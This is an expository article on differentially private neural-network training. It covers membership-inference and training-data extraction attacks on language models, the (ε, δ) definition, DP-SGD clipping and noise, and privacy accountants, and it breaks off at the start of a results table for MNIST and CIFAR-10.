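# Differentially private training of neural networks: from DP-SGD to private language models, and why text is harder than images

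## What a trained model can reveal, and what differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the outcome of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. Researchers have since applied it to training neural networks, where the outcome is a model with millions or billions of numerical parameters and the data may include medical images, emails or text typed on phones. In practice, this means limiting how much each piece of data contributes to training and then adding random noise. The noise hides individual contributions but makes the model less accurate, and combining privacy with accuracy has proved harder for text than for images.

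### How a model comes to leak

A neural network computes an output from an input using adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, an engineer picks a loss function, a formula whose value is large when the output is far from the correct answer, and a computer searches for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small. The usual search method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the computer draws a small random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The computer averages the gradients in the batch and shifts the parameters a little in the opposite direction. It repeats this with new batches for thousands of steps or many more. One full pass through the training data is called an epoch.

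For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the task is to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual passage. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the ideal solution to this task is to memorize what follows every beginning in the training set. Large models trained on a great deal of text stay far from that on average, but they do memorize some passages, and those pose a privacy risk.

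The least revealing attack is membership inference, in which an attacker with a record and access to a trained model tries to tell whether the record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, did this without seeing inside the model. They trained "shadow" models on data they controlled, so they knew which records each had trained on, and then trained another model to recognize how outputs differ between records a model has trained on and records it hasn't. Against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 shopping records, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% and 74% respectively. On hospital discharge records it exceeded 70%. Random guessing would get 50%. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease,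 learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal the diagnosis.

Those models were small. A shadow model takes about as much compute to train as its target, so for years the attack was impractical for large language models, and substitutes that needed less compute often did no better than guessing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but only weakly. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training set, stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, for a single epoch (guessing gives 0.5). The attack was stronger when models saw the same data more than once. For one model with 44 million parameters, making two passes over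 half the data instead of one pass over all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Extraction goes further and recovers the training text itself. In the best-known demonstration, from December 2020, Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. They generated 600,000 passages with it and looked for ones that were likely to be memorized, such as passages to which GPT-2 gave a high probability although a smaller model did not, or although a compression program could barely shrink them. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 were memorized training text. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, which that person had put online as the contact for a software project. Carlini and colleagues had chosen GPT-2 partly because its training data was public, but the same attack on a model trained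 on private email could expose private information.

How often a string occurs in the training data strongly affects whether a model reproduces it. Earlier tests had planted artificial secrets in the data, but this one used naturally occurring strings, Reddit links that a single web page listed varying numbers of times. Given the same prompt, the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none.

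Better models still reveal their training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) recovered over 10,000 distinct training examples word for word from ChatGPT, using queries that cost $200. Since then, A. Feder Cooper and co-workers have extracted an entire book of more than 300 pages, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, almost verbatim from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Cooper's *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) distinguishes two ideas that are often confused: memorization, in which a model's parameters encode the text in some form, and extraction, in which the text appears in the model's output. Inferring memorization from output requires a long match, and the field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. A match of five words, the threshold in a study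 that Cooper criticizes, can easily occur by chance.

Resistance to one attack also does not imply resistance to another. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could identify an example as a member and how easily they could extract it. A developer who hardens a model against known attacks therefore learns little about how it will withstand future ones, which is the reason to want a guarantee that does not depend on any particular attack.

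### The definition, symbol by symbol

Take a dataset D and a second dataset D′ that is identical except that one unit of data is missing. Two such datasets are adjacent. Now run the same randomized procedure M on each. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for all adjacent datasets, taken in either order, and for every set S of possible outcomes,

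Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

For a neural network, M is the whole training run, including its random batches and noise, and the outcome is the trained parameters. S could be the set of all parameter settings for which the model correctly completes "Anna's phone number is". The inequality then limits how much including Anna's record in the training data can raise the probability of that result.

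The privacy unit is what D contains and D′ lacks. In the experiments of Abadi and colleagues, it is one image with its label, so the guarantee is example-level. If the unit is everything that came from one person, the guarantee is user-level, and the difference is large for someone who contributed a thousand photographs. For text, even choosing the unit is hard.

The number ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which a probability may change. At ε = 0 the outcome could not depend on the data, and the model would be useless. Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates a moderate value with a poll on drug use. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth on heads. On tails, they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second coin. A drug user answers yes with probability 75%, and anyone else with probability 25%. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural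 logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Each respondent can plausibly claim that the coin decided the answer, but the pollster can still estimate the overall rate.

The definition also allows for a small probability, δ (delta), and de Fondeville (2026) explains in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* that it guarantees nothing about what happens within that probability. For example, a procedure that picks one of N records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, yet it exposes someone's data every time. This is why Abadi and colleagues want δ to be smaller than 1/N.

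The meaning of ε is easiest to see from the attacker's side. Suppose the attacker knows every record except Anna's and suspects that hers is in the dataset too. Ted derives from Bayes' rule that, if δ = 0, seeing the outcome can multiply the odds that her record is included by at most e^ε. A suspicion of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 2 these rise to at most 7.39 to 99, a probability of about 7%. At ε = 8 they rise to at most 2,981 to 99, a probability of about 97%.

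| ε | Factor e^ε | Suspicion of 1% rises to at most | Suspicion of 50% rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

NIST, the US standards agency, has issued guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims. Its example of a claim that needs scrutiny is a vendor's promise that re-identification will be impossible. No row of the table supports that promise, and at ε = 8 the definition alone rules out very little. However, the table's figures are upper limits for an attacker with nearly complete knowledge. The attacks of Hayes and colleagues were far from certain even on models with no privacy protection, so a model trained at ε = 8 may be much safer in practice than the 97% limit implies. That would be an empirical finding about known attacks, not something the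 guarantee establishes.

### Sensitivity and Gaussian noise

The standard way to satisfy the definition is to compute the true answer and add noise in proportion to its sensitivity, which is the most that one privacy unit can change the answer. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the average age of 10,000 patients, with one record each. It adds up the ages, counting anyone over 100 as 100. Adding or removing one patient then changes the sum by at most 100, so the sensitivity is 100. Without the cap, the sum would have no such bound, since one typing error could add an age of 40,000.

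The Gaussian mechanism adds to this sum a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ × 100. The factor σ is the noise multiplier. For ε below 1, Abadi and colleagues give the condition

δ ≥ ⅘ · exp(−(σε)² / 2)

so ε = 0.5 with δ = 10⁻⁵ needs a σ of about 9.5. The noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 950 years, which sounds absurd until the hospital divides by 10,000. On the average it comes to 0.095 of a year, about five weeks. With only 100 patients the same guarantee would blur the average by nine and a half years. Individuals are cheap to hide in a large crowd and expensive to hide in a small one, and most of what is difficult about private training goes back to this arithmetic. (A gradient is a long list of numbers instead of a single sum. There the mechanism adds independent noise to every entry, and the sensitivity is the greatest length of the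 change that one unit can cause.)

One noise level satisfies many pairs of ε and δ. A σ of 9.5 also gives ε = 0.9 with δ around 10⁻¹⁶, so an ε quoted without its δ is incomplete. With Gaussian noise, δ is never exactly zero for any ε. De Fondeville calls this failing gracefully, because on rare outcomes the attacker's confidence can get arbitrarily close to certainty but never reach it.

### What follows from the definition

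Privacy losses add up, a property known as composition. If two procedures with independent noise are each ε-private, the probability of seeing a particular pair of results is the product of the separate probabilities. Removing one record changes each probability by at most a factor of e^ε, so it changes the product by at most a factor of e^(2ε). The δs add as well. Every gradient step in training uses the data again, so ten thousand steps at ε = 0.1 each would add up to ε = 1,000, too weak a guarantee to be useful. Plain addition overstates the loss, however. A privacy accountant, a procedure that tracks the total loss over all steps, gives a tighter bound, which did much to make private neural networks feasible.

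Anything computed from a private result without going back to the data is private to the same degree, a property called post-processing. The hospital's division by 10,000 is an example, if the hospital treats that number as public. If every noisy gradient is private and the accountant has counted them all, the total guarantee also covers the final parameters, the text the model generates, and the output of any attack that uses only the model, including attacks not yet invented.

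Example-level privacy weakens quickly for groups of records, and it can give no protection to someone with many examples in the training set. Abadi and colleagues name group privacy as a property without giving a rate, but the rate follows from the definition. Removing k records one at a time passes through k adjacent pairs of datasets. Each step allows a factor of e^ε, so the total factor is e^(kε), and the slack grows from δ to δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Suppose ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a person has ten photographs in the training set. The factor for all ten is e^20, nearly half a billion, and the slack is far above 1, so the inequality holds for any procedure.

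An attacker's outside knowledge does not weaken the guarantee. The attacker may know everything about the other records and, in the setting of Abadi and colleagues, may even have supplied them. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) makes this precise by showing that the guarantee remains meaningful against arbitrary outside knowledge as long as δ is smaller than about ε²/n, where n is the size of the dataset. When ε is small, this is a stricter requirement than δ < 1/n.

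### What the promise leaves out

Dwork, in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, puts the undertaking to someone who lets a study use their data in these words: "you will not be affected, adversely or otherwise". Her own parable shows how to read it. In Dwork (2011), an analysis finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. They go up whether or not Mary's data was in the study. The finding harmed her and her participation did not, so differential privacy has nothing to object to. (The finding also helped her, since she went on to join a programme to quit.)

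Under an older, stricter ideal in statistics, a model should reveal nothing about a person that one could not have known without it. Shokri and colleagues explain why no useful model can meet this standard. If a model learns a correlation between visible traits and a genetic disease, that correlation also applies to people whose data the model's maker never had, and hiding it would defeat the model's purpose.

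Differential privacy limits what one unit's presence in the data can reveal, but it doesn't protect facts that the remaining data also reveals. This boundary is fairly clear in hospital records where each patient has one row. It is not clear in text, where forty colleagues may mention the same person's illness in forty emails. At any usual ε, example-level privacy becomes too weak to protect that fact well before the fortieth email. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) object that the definition assumes records with clear borders, each matching one person's private information, which most natural language lacks.

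## DP-SGD in 2016: clipping, noise and counting the privacy cost

The Gaussian mechanism works only on a quantity with a known sensitivity, and for some years nobody had a suitable one for neural networks. Early work dealt with simpler models. In 2013 Shuang Song, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Anand Sarwate published a version of stochastic gradient descent that adds noise to every update. In 2014 Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta worked out how accurate private training can be on convex problems such as logistic regression, where every local minimum is also a global one. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) point out in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* that this kind of theory usually assumes a known limit on the length of any example's gradient. If that limit is 2 and a step averages 100 gradients, one example can change the average by at most 0.02, and the noise is scaled to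 that figure. For a deep network nobody knows such a limit, because finding it would mean searching all possible examples and parameters for the longest gradient.

In 2015, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov trained neural networks by having several participants keep their data to themselves and send noisy updates to a central authority. They estimated the sensitivity without strictly enforcing it, and they stated the privacy loss separately for each parameter, although the losses add up across a network's many thousands of parameters. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues put each participant's total ε at more than several thousand, which amounts to no protection. Their own algorithm, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), brought ε down to single digits in 2016 and is still the standard method.

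### Where the noise has to go

Abadi and colleagues concluded that training a network in the ordinary way and then adding noise sized for the worst case to the finished parameters would destroy the model's usefulness. The Gaussian mechanism scales its noise to the sensitivity of those parameters, which is the most they can change when one example is removed. Removing an example changes the first step that uses it, so every later gradient is computed at different parameters. After thousands of steps, nobody has a useful limit on how far apart the two runs may be.

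Adding noise to each gradient step makes the privacy analysis manageable. The parameters at the start of a step come from earlier noisy steps and can be treated as fixed, so an example can affect the step only through its own gradient. Because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, the guarantee for the noisy gradients also covers the final model.

The size of a single gradient is still a problem. Lee and Kifer (2020), in *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping*, explain that with millions of weights the worst-case gradient can be large enough to overflow the computer's arithmetic, and that rescaling the inputs does not prevent this. Noise large enough to mask such a gradient would make the computation useless. Abadi and colleagues therefore enforce a limit on the size of the gradients.

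### One training step

Training starts from random parameters and repeats the following step.

1. The computer goes through all N training examples and includes each one with probability q = L/N, independently of the others. Abadi and colleagues call the resulting group a lot, and L is its expected size.
2. For each example in the lot, it computes the gradient g of the loss on that example alone.
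3. It measures the length ‖g‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and replaces g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient no longer than the clipping norm C stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients. To every entry of the sum it then adds an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
5. It divides the noisy sum by L.
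6. It multiplies the result by the learning rate, a small number that sets how far each step goes, and subtracts it from the parameters.

After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. So C is the sensitivity and σ is the noise multiplier, as in the hospital example. DP-SGD divides by the fixed number L because the actual size of the lot depends on who is in the data.

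With C = 1, σ = 4 and a lot of two examples, suppose a model with two parameters has per-example gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so DP-SGD divides it by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5, which is less than C, so it stays unchanged. The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 1.2). If the two noise draws are 2.0 and −5.0, the noisy sum is (2.9, −3.8), and dividing by the lot size gives (1.45, −1.9). The second entry now has the wrong sign, so the step moves that parameter in the wrong direction.

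With 600 examples, half of each kind, the clipped sum would be (270, 360), and the same noise would hardly change it. Dividing by 600 gives an average of (0.45, 0.6), with noise of standard deviation 4/600, about 0.007, on each entry. This standard deviation, σC/L, is the noise-batch ratio.

Real models have far more than two parameters, and noise on every entry adds up to a long vector. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, trained a language model on mathematics problems in this way, with one problem as the privacy unit and 4.6 million adjustable parameters. The noise in a typical step had a length of about 0.45, eight to nine times the maximum possible length of the averaged clipped gradient, 0.055. The model still learned, because the noise spreads over all 4.6 million directions and partly cancels between steps. By their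 figures, the noise along the gradient had a standard deviation of only about 0.0002 in a typical step.

### Why clipping comes before averaging

Engineers also clip gradients to keep ordinary training stable, but they usually clip the average. That would take much less computation here, but it would undermine the privacy calculation, because one example with an enormous gradient can reverse the average of a whole lot. The clipped average could have length C in one direction with that example and length C in the opposite direction without it, so the sensitivity would be 2C however large the lot. Clipping each gradient before averaging limits the change from one example to C/L. For a lot of 600, clipping after averaging would require 1,200 times as much noise for the same guarantee.

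Clipping can also bias training, because the average of the clipped gradients generally differs from the average gradient. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model with a single parameter x must fit the values −3, −3 and 9, with loss ½(x − a)² for each value a. The gradient for each value is x − a, and the best x is the mean, 1. At x = 1 the gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which cancel out. Clipping with C = 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, whose average is ⅓, so training moves x away from 1. Because the gradient from the value 9 can't exceed C in size, x settles only at −2.5, where the clipped gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −1.

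In a second example the values are −3 and 3. For any x between −2 and 2 the clipped gradients are 1 and −1, which cancel, so the algorithm can stop anywhere in that range even though the best answer is 0.

A smaller learning rate does not remove the bias caused by clipping. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that DP-SGD's error includes a bias of order min(s², s⁴/C²), where s² is the variance of the gradients across random draws and C is the clipping threshold, and that no better analysis can remove it. In the paper's experiments on a quadratic function and a small dataset, smaller steps improved the result only when gradients were not clipped.

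DP-SGD nevertheless works, often with a small C. Chen and colleagues offer symmetry as an explanation. If the individual gradients scatter symmetrically around their average, clipping errors on one side offset those on the other, and the clipped gradients still point the right way on average, even when clipping shrinks nearly all of them. When they projected gradients from private training on two datasets onto random planes, the gradients were lopsided at the start but soon became roughly symmetric. This is compatible with the unavoidable bias, which concerns the worst distribution of gradients, but a visual check on two datasets doesn't show that the same holds for others. One would expect the symmetry to fail on data with a few unusual examples, like the 9 above.

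Chen and colleagues also propose adding noise to each gradient before clipping it. This makes the gradients' distribution more symmetric and provably reduces the bias, whatever the original distribution, but it also makes the gradients more variable. This extra noise does not count towards privacy, so the usual noise must still be added after clipping.

### Choosing the clipping norm

The clipping threshold C does not affect ε, because the sensitivity and the noise both grow in proportion to C and their ratio stays the same. C affects only accuracy, since a small C distorts the gradient more and a large C adds more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training.

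That median is itself computed from the private data. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, say that anyone who uses private data to choose C should count the privacy cost of doing so. Researchers often leave it out. Zhao and colleagues followed the usual convention of stating ε for the reported run only, without counting the trial runs used to choose its settings. The exact choice of C mattered little in their case, since halving or doubling it made no detectable difference to accuracy.

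A network's layers can have gradients of very different sizes. In the colour-image experiments of Abadi and colleagues, the gradients of the last layer were about twice as long as those of the two before it, so they gave that layer a clipping norm twice as large. McMahan and colleagues explain that limiting each of m layers to C/√m keeps the length of the whole gradient within C. For four layers and C = 1, the limit on each layer is 0.5, since 4 × 0.5² = 1. Separate limits stop one layer with large gradients from shrinking all the others, but they can clip more than the overall limit requires. An example whose whole gradient lies in one layer, with length 0.9, is within the overall limit of 1 but is still cut to 0.5.

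To avoid this, McMahan and colleagues propose joint clipping, which divides each layer's gradient by a typical size for that layer, clips the combined gradient once, adds noise, and multiplies the sizes back in. Suppose one part of the gradient has length up to 1 and another up to 100, and for any example one of them is zero. Without rescaling, clipping them together would require the same noise level for both, which would either hide the small part or protect the large one too little. With rescaling, each part gets noise in proportion to its typical size.

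### The cost of per-example gradients

Ordinary training computes a single gradient for the total loss of a batch, and that gradient takes as much memory as the model. For clipping, the software has to compute the length of each example's gradient before adding it to the rest. In a network with 10 million 4-byte parameters, one gradient takes up 40 megabytes, and the gradients of 128 examples take up about 5 gigabytes.

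Abadi and colleagues dealt with this partly by separating the lot from the batch. A batch is the group of examples the processor handles at once, and the computer can process a lot in several batches before adding noise. Their method for computing many gradients at once did not cover convolutional layers, the standard component of image networks. For colour images, they therefore trained those layers on a dataset they treated as public and used DP-SGD only on the remaining layers.

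Others computed the gradients one at a time in a loop, which gives up the parallel processing that makes graphics cards fast. Lee and Kifer report slowdowns of up to a hundredfold. Their method avoids storing each example's gradient by calculating its length, ‖g‖, from intermediate results that the software already produces when it computes a gradient. It then multiplies each example's loss by a weight, min(1, C/‖g‖), and the gradient of the weighted total is exactly the sum of the clipped gradients. On batches of 128, this was 54 to 94 times as fast as the loop, depending on the model.

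McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *JAX-Privacy*, object that this trick requires special code for each type of layer and usually a second pass through the network, and that checking it takes an expert. Their software library, which Google has used to train language models, splits a batch into small groups. It computes and clips the gradients within a group in parallel, adds them to a running sum and moves on, so an engineer can trade speed against memory by changing the group size. On a single graphics card and with models of up to about 100 million parameters, they compared the speed of private training with that of ordinary training:

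| Type of network | Speed relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Convolutional (images) | 41–50% |
| Transformer (text) | 62–75% |
| State-space model (another network for sequences) | 80–100% |

In the same comparison, the slowdown was about tenfold for a medium-sized convolutional network in Opacus, a widely used library for private training, so much of the slowdown depends on the software.

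McMahan and colleagues also describe a shortcut that takes less computation but changes the algorithm. It averages the gradients of about ten examples and clips the average. With 100 examples in ten such groups, the sum has ten terms of length at most C instead of a hundred, while the noise stays the same. The noise can then be up to ten times larger relative to the sum, which is why smaller groups often give better models.

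Mistakes in any of this code are hard to notice. Bugs in ordinary training usually make the model worse, but McKenna and colleagues warn that bugs in the privacy steps often make it better, because a model trained with too little noise learns smoothly and scores well.

### Privacy from random sampling

The noise added in a single step gives only modest protection. Much of the rest comes from choosing each lot at random, because an attacker who studies one step does not know whether Anna's record was in it.

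The gain is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability of some outcome when her record is absent from the data, and suppose that a step that certainly uses her record can raise it to at most e^ε · p. If the step uses her record only with probability q, the outcome has probability at most

(1 − q) · p + q · e^ε · p = p · (1 + q(e^ε − 1))

For ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the factor falls from 2.72 to 1.017, so the ε of the step falls from 1 to 0.017. Sampling also multiplies the slack δ by q. This effect is called amplification by sampling, and for small ε it multiplies ε by roughly q.

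The formula holds only if the attacker doesn't learn who was in each lot. McMahan and colleagues add that the size of the lot must also stay secret, or be published only with noise. The formula also requires an independent random draw for each example at each step. In practice, Abadi and colleagues shuffled the data and cut it into lots of equal size, which their proof does not cover.

Their main illustration uses q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, or 100 epochs. The simplest way to count the privacy loss is to add up the ε of each step. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) gives the exact formula for Gaussian noise. By that formula, a step that certainly used Anna's record would have an ε of 1.2 at a δ of about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Sampling reduces this ε to about 0.023, so the 10,000 steps add up to an ε of 229.

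Addition assumes that every step leaks as much as it possibly can, and always in the same direction. In fact the noise makes some outcomes look as if Anna's record were present and others as if it were absent, so the leaks partly cancel. A theorem from 2010, called strong or advanced composition, takes account of this. For k steps that are each ε-private, with ε small, the total is

ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

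where δ′ is an extra slack that one can choose freely. The first term grows with the square root of the number of steps. In the illustration, Abadi and colleagues get a total of 9.34 from strong composition. That is still a weak guarantee, since e^9.34 is more than 11,000.

### The moments accountant

Strong composition uses only the (ε, δ) of each step, so its bound must hold for the worst procedure with those values, which leaks more than Gaussian noise does. The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues invented for DP-SGD, uses more information about the noise and gives a total ε of 1.26 for the same run.

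It starts from the privacy loss of an outcome o,

c(o) = ln( Pr(M(D) = o) / Pr(M(D′) = o) )

which measures how strongly the outcome points to the dataset with Anna's record over the one without it. (For continuous outcomes, the probabilities are heights of the bell curves.) Since the outcome is random, so is the privacy loss. Consider a step that certainly uses her record, and suppose that her gradient has the full length C. Measured in units of C, the noisy sum along her gradient follows a bell curve around 1 if her record is present and around 0 if it is absent. Dividing one curve by the other gives a privacy loss of (2z − 1)/(2σ²) at the point z. With her record present, it has a mean of 1/(2σ²) and a standard deviation of 1/σ, or about 0.03 and 0.25 for σ = 4.

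Sampling with q = 0.01 cuts the standard deviation of each step's privacy loss to about a hundredth and the mean to about a ten-thousandth. Over 10,000 steps the means add up, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps, by a factor of 100. The mean returns to about 0.03 and the standard deviation to about 0.25, so the whole training run reveals roughly as much as a single step that uses all the data. An ε of 1.26 is almost five standard deviations above the mean, so outcomes with a larger loss are rare enough to be covered by δ.

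To turn this into a proof, Abadi and colleagues track the log moments of the privacy loss. The log moment of order λ is

A(λ) = ln E[ e^(λ · c(o)) ]

where E stands for the average over the random outcome, and they take the largest value over all adjacent datasets. The exponential turns the sum of the losses into a product. Because the steps use independent noise, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and its logarithm is a sum. The log moment of the whole run is therefore at most the sum of the log moments of its steps. This remains true although each step starts from parameters that the earlier steps produced.

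The last part of the proof converts the total back into ε and δ. If the average of e^(λc) is e^(A(λ)), then by Markov's inequality the probability that c exceeds ε is at most e^(A(λ) − λε). All outcomes with a smaller loss satisfy the definition of differential privacy with factor e^ε, and δ absorbs the others. Hence

δ = e^(A(λ) − λε), or ε = (A(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

One may use whichever λ gives the smallest ε.

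For Gaussian noise with sampling, the leading term of the log moment of one step is about q²λ(λ + 1)/(2σ²). In the illustration, T · q² = 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so the total over T steps is

A(λ) = T · q² · λ(λ + 1)/(2σ²) = λ(λ + 1)/32

With ln(1/δ) = 11.51, this gives ε = (λ + 1)/32 + 11.51/λ.

| λ | (λ + 1)/32 | 11.51/λ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 2.30 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1.15 | 1.50 |
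| 19 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 1.35 |

The minimum ε is 1.23, at λ = 19. Two small corrections from the proof, e^(1/σ²) − 1 in place of 1/σ² and an extra factor of 1/(1 − q), raise it to 1.26. Abadi and colleagues state a general bound for A(λ) that is about twice as large as the expression used here, because they round up for simplicity, and it would give an ε of about 1.76. Their software avoids this overestimate by computing the moments numerically.

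Minimizing over λ in general gives a useful rule of thumb:

ε ≈ q · √(2T · ln(1/δ)) / σ

Doubling the noise multiplier halves ε, and training for four times as many steps doubles it. In Abadi and colleagues' figures, for example, extending training from 100 to 400 epochs raises ε to 2.55 under the moments accountant and to 24.22 under strong composition.

The rule also shows the trade-off in choosing the lot size. If the lot grows from 600 to 2,400 examples and the number of epochs stays the same, q is four times as large and T a quarter as large, so ε stays the same only if σ doubles to 8. The noise-batch ratio halves, from 4C/600 to 8C/2,400, which makes each step more accurate, but there are a quarter as many steps. On MNIST, Abadi and colleagues found that lots of roughly √N examples worked best. McMahan and colleagues prefer larger lots whenever the dataset is large and the extra computation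 is feasible.

### Later accountants

In 2017 Ilya Mironov, one of the inventors of the moments accountant, published a more general notion called Rényi differential privacy. It limits the Rényi divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence of order λ + 1 is the log moment A(λ) divided by λ. For each order, the divergences of the steps add up. One then converts the totals for many orders into values of ε and keeps the smallest. In the version that Lee and Kifer use, the conversion adds ln(1/δ)/(order − 1) to the total, which is the same calculation as in the table above, written in different notation.

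Better conversions have appeared since. One from 2020 has the form

ε = R + ln(1 − 1/a) − ln(δ · a)/(a − 1)

where a is the order and R the total divergence. Applied to the 2016 illustration at order 17, it gives about 1.04 instead of 1.26.

Any conversion from moments loses something, because a moment is only a summary of the distribution of the privacy loss. A second family of accountants keeps the whole distribution, the privacy loss distribution. The computer stores it on a fine grid of values. Since privacy losses add up over the steps, the distribution for the whole run is the convolution of the distributions for each step, the same operation that gives the distribution of the sum of two dice. A standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, makes this quick even for hundreds of thousands of steps. The exact slack for a given ε is then

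δ = E[ max(0, 1 − e^(ε − c)) ]

The 2016 proof counted the full probability of every outcome with a privacy loss above ε towards δ. Here an outcome counts only for the part of its probability that exceeds e^ε times its probability under the neighbouring dataset, so an outcome with a loss barely above ε adds almost nothing to δ.

Gopi and colleagues use loss distributions to compute upper and lower bounds on the true ε, and the two nearly coincide. In their example, the Rényi accountant considerably overestimates ε. An accountant that approximates the total loss with a single bell curve underestimates ε, which is worse because the training is then less private than reported. *Connect the Dots* (2022) adds that loss distributions also work for procedures whose moments are infinite, which the older methods cannot handle. By 2025, loss distributions were a common way to analyse DP-SGD, according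 to *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025).

Zhao and colleagues report ε computed by both methods for the same settings. Each row is for 50 steps on 6,988 problems with an expected lot size of 128.

| Noise multiplier σ | ε by privacy loss distribution | ε by Rényi accounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.002 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| 0.612 | 4.24 | 5.32 |
| 0.484 | 8.00 | 9.83 |

The noise and the resulting model are the same in both columns, and the model is equally safe or unsafe against any attack, because only the proof has improved. McMahan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a ledger of every random draw and every noisy sum during training, so that someone can recompute ε later if a tighter method appears. Comparing results across years also requires care, because an ε of 8 from 2016 usually means more noise than an ε of 8 today.

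With tighter privacy accounting, an engineer who has not yet trained a model can add less noise for the same ε and gain accuracy, which McKenna and colleagues call "free" utility. Gopi and colleagues note that reducing the computed ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many epochs within the same privacy budget.

For lots drawn as Abadi and colleagues assume, loss distributions give the tightest result. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found that a Rényi accountant can do better when every lot has the same fixed size and adjacent datasets differ by the replacement of one example. Replacing an example can change the clipped sum by up to 2C, because the new gradient may point in the opposite direction to the old one. An accountant based on loss distributions needs a worst case that holds for all values of ε at once. A Rényi accountant needs a worst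 case for only one order at a time, which can be less pessimistic. In many of Bok's settings, the Rényi accountant gave a smaller ε once the number of steps was large, although loss distributions often did better with few steps.

All these accountants assume an attacker who sees the noisy gradient of every step, whereas someone who downloads a model sees only the final parameters. Researchers have proved smaller privacy losses for that case, and in some of their results ε stops growing however long training continues. Bok notes that these proofs depend on restrictive assumptions, such as a convex loss function. For deep networks, the standard accountants still count the privacy loss from every step.

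## Private image classification, 2016 to 2026

Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on two standard sets of small images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey and 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, in colour and 32 pixels square, each showing one of ten things, such as a ship, a cat or a dog. CIFAR-10 proved much harder to learn privately, and researchers have used it as their main benchmark since.

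### The 2016 results

For MNIST, Abadi and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units. Before training, they shrank each image from 784 numbers to 60 by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. Those directions depend on the data, so finding them privately required adding noise and used part of the privacy budget. Even so, this step raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

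The CIFAR-10 network had two convolutional layers, which detect small visual patterns anywhere in the image, followed by two fully connected layers of 384 units each and an output layer. The convolutional layers were pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar public dataset with different images and classes, so DP-SGD had to train only the later layers. Without privacy, the network reached 86% accuracy when all its layers were trained on CIFAR-10, but only about 80% with the pretrained convolutional layers, so 80% is the fair comparison for the private results. In the table, δ is 10⁻⁵.

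| ε | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
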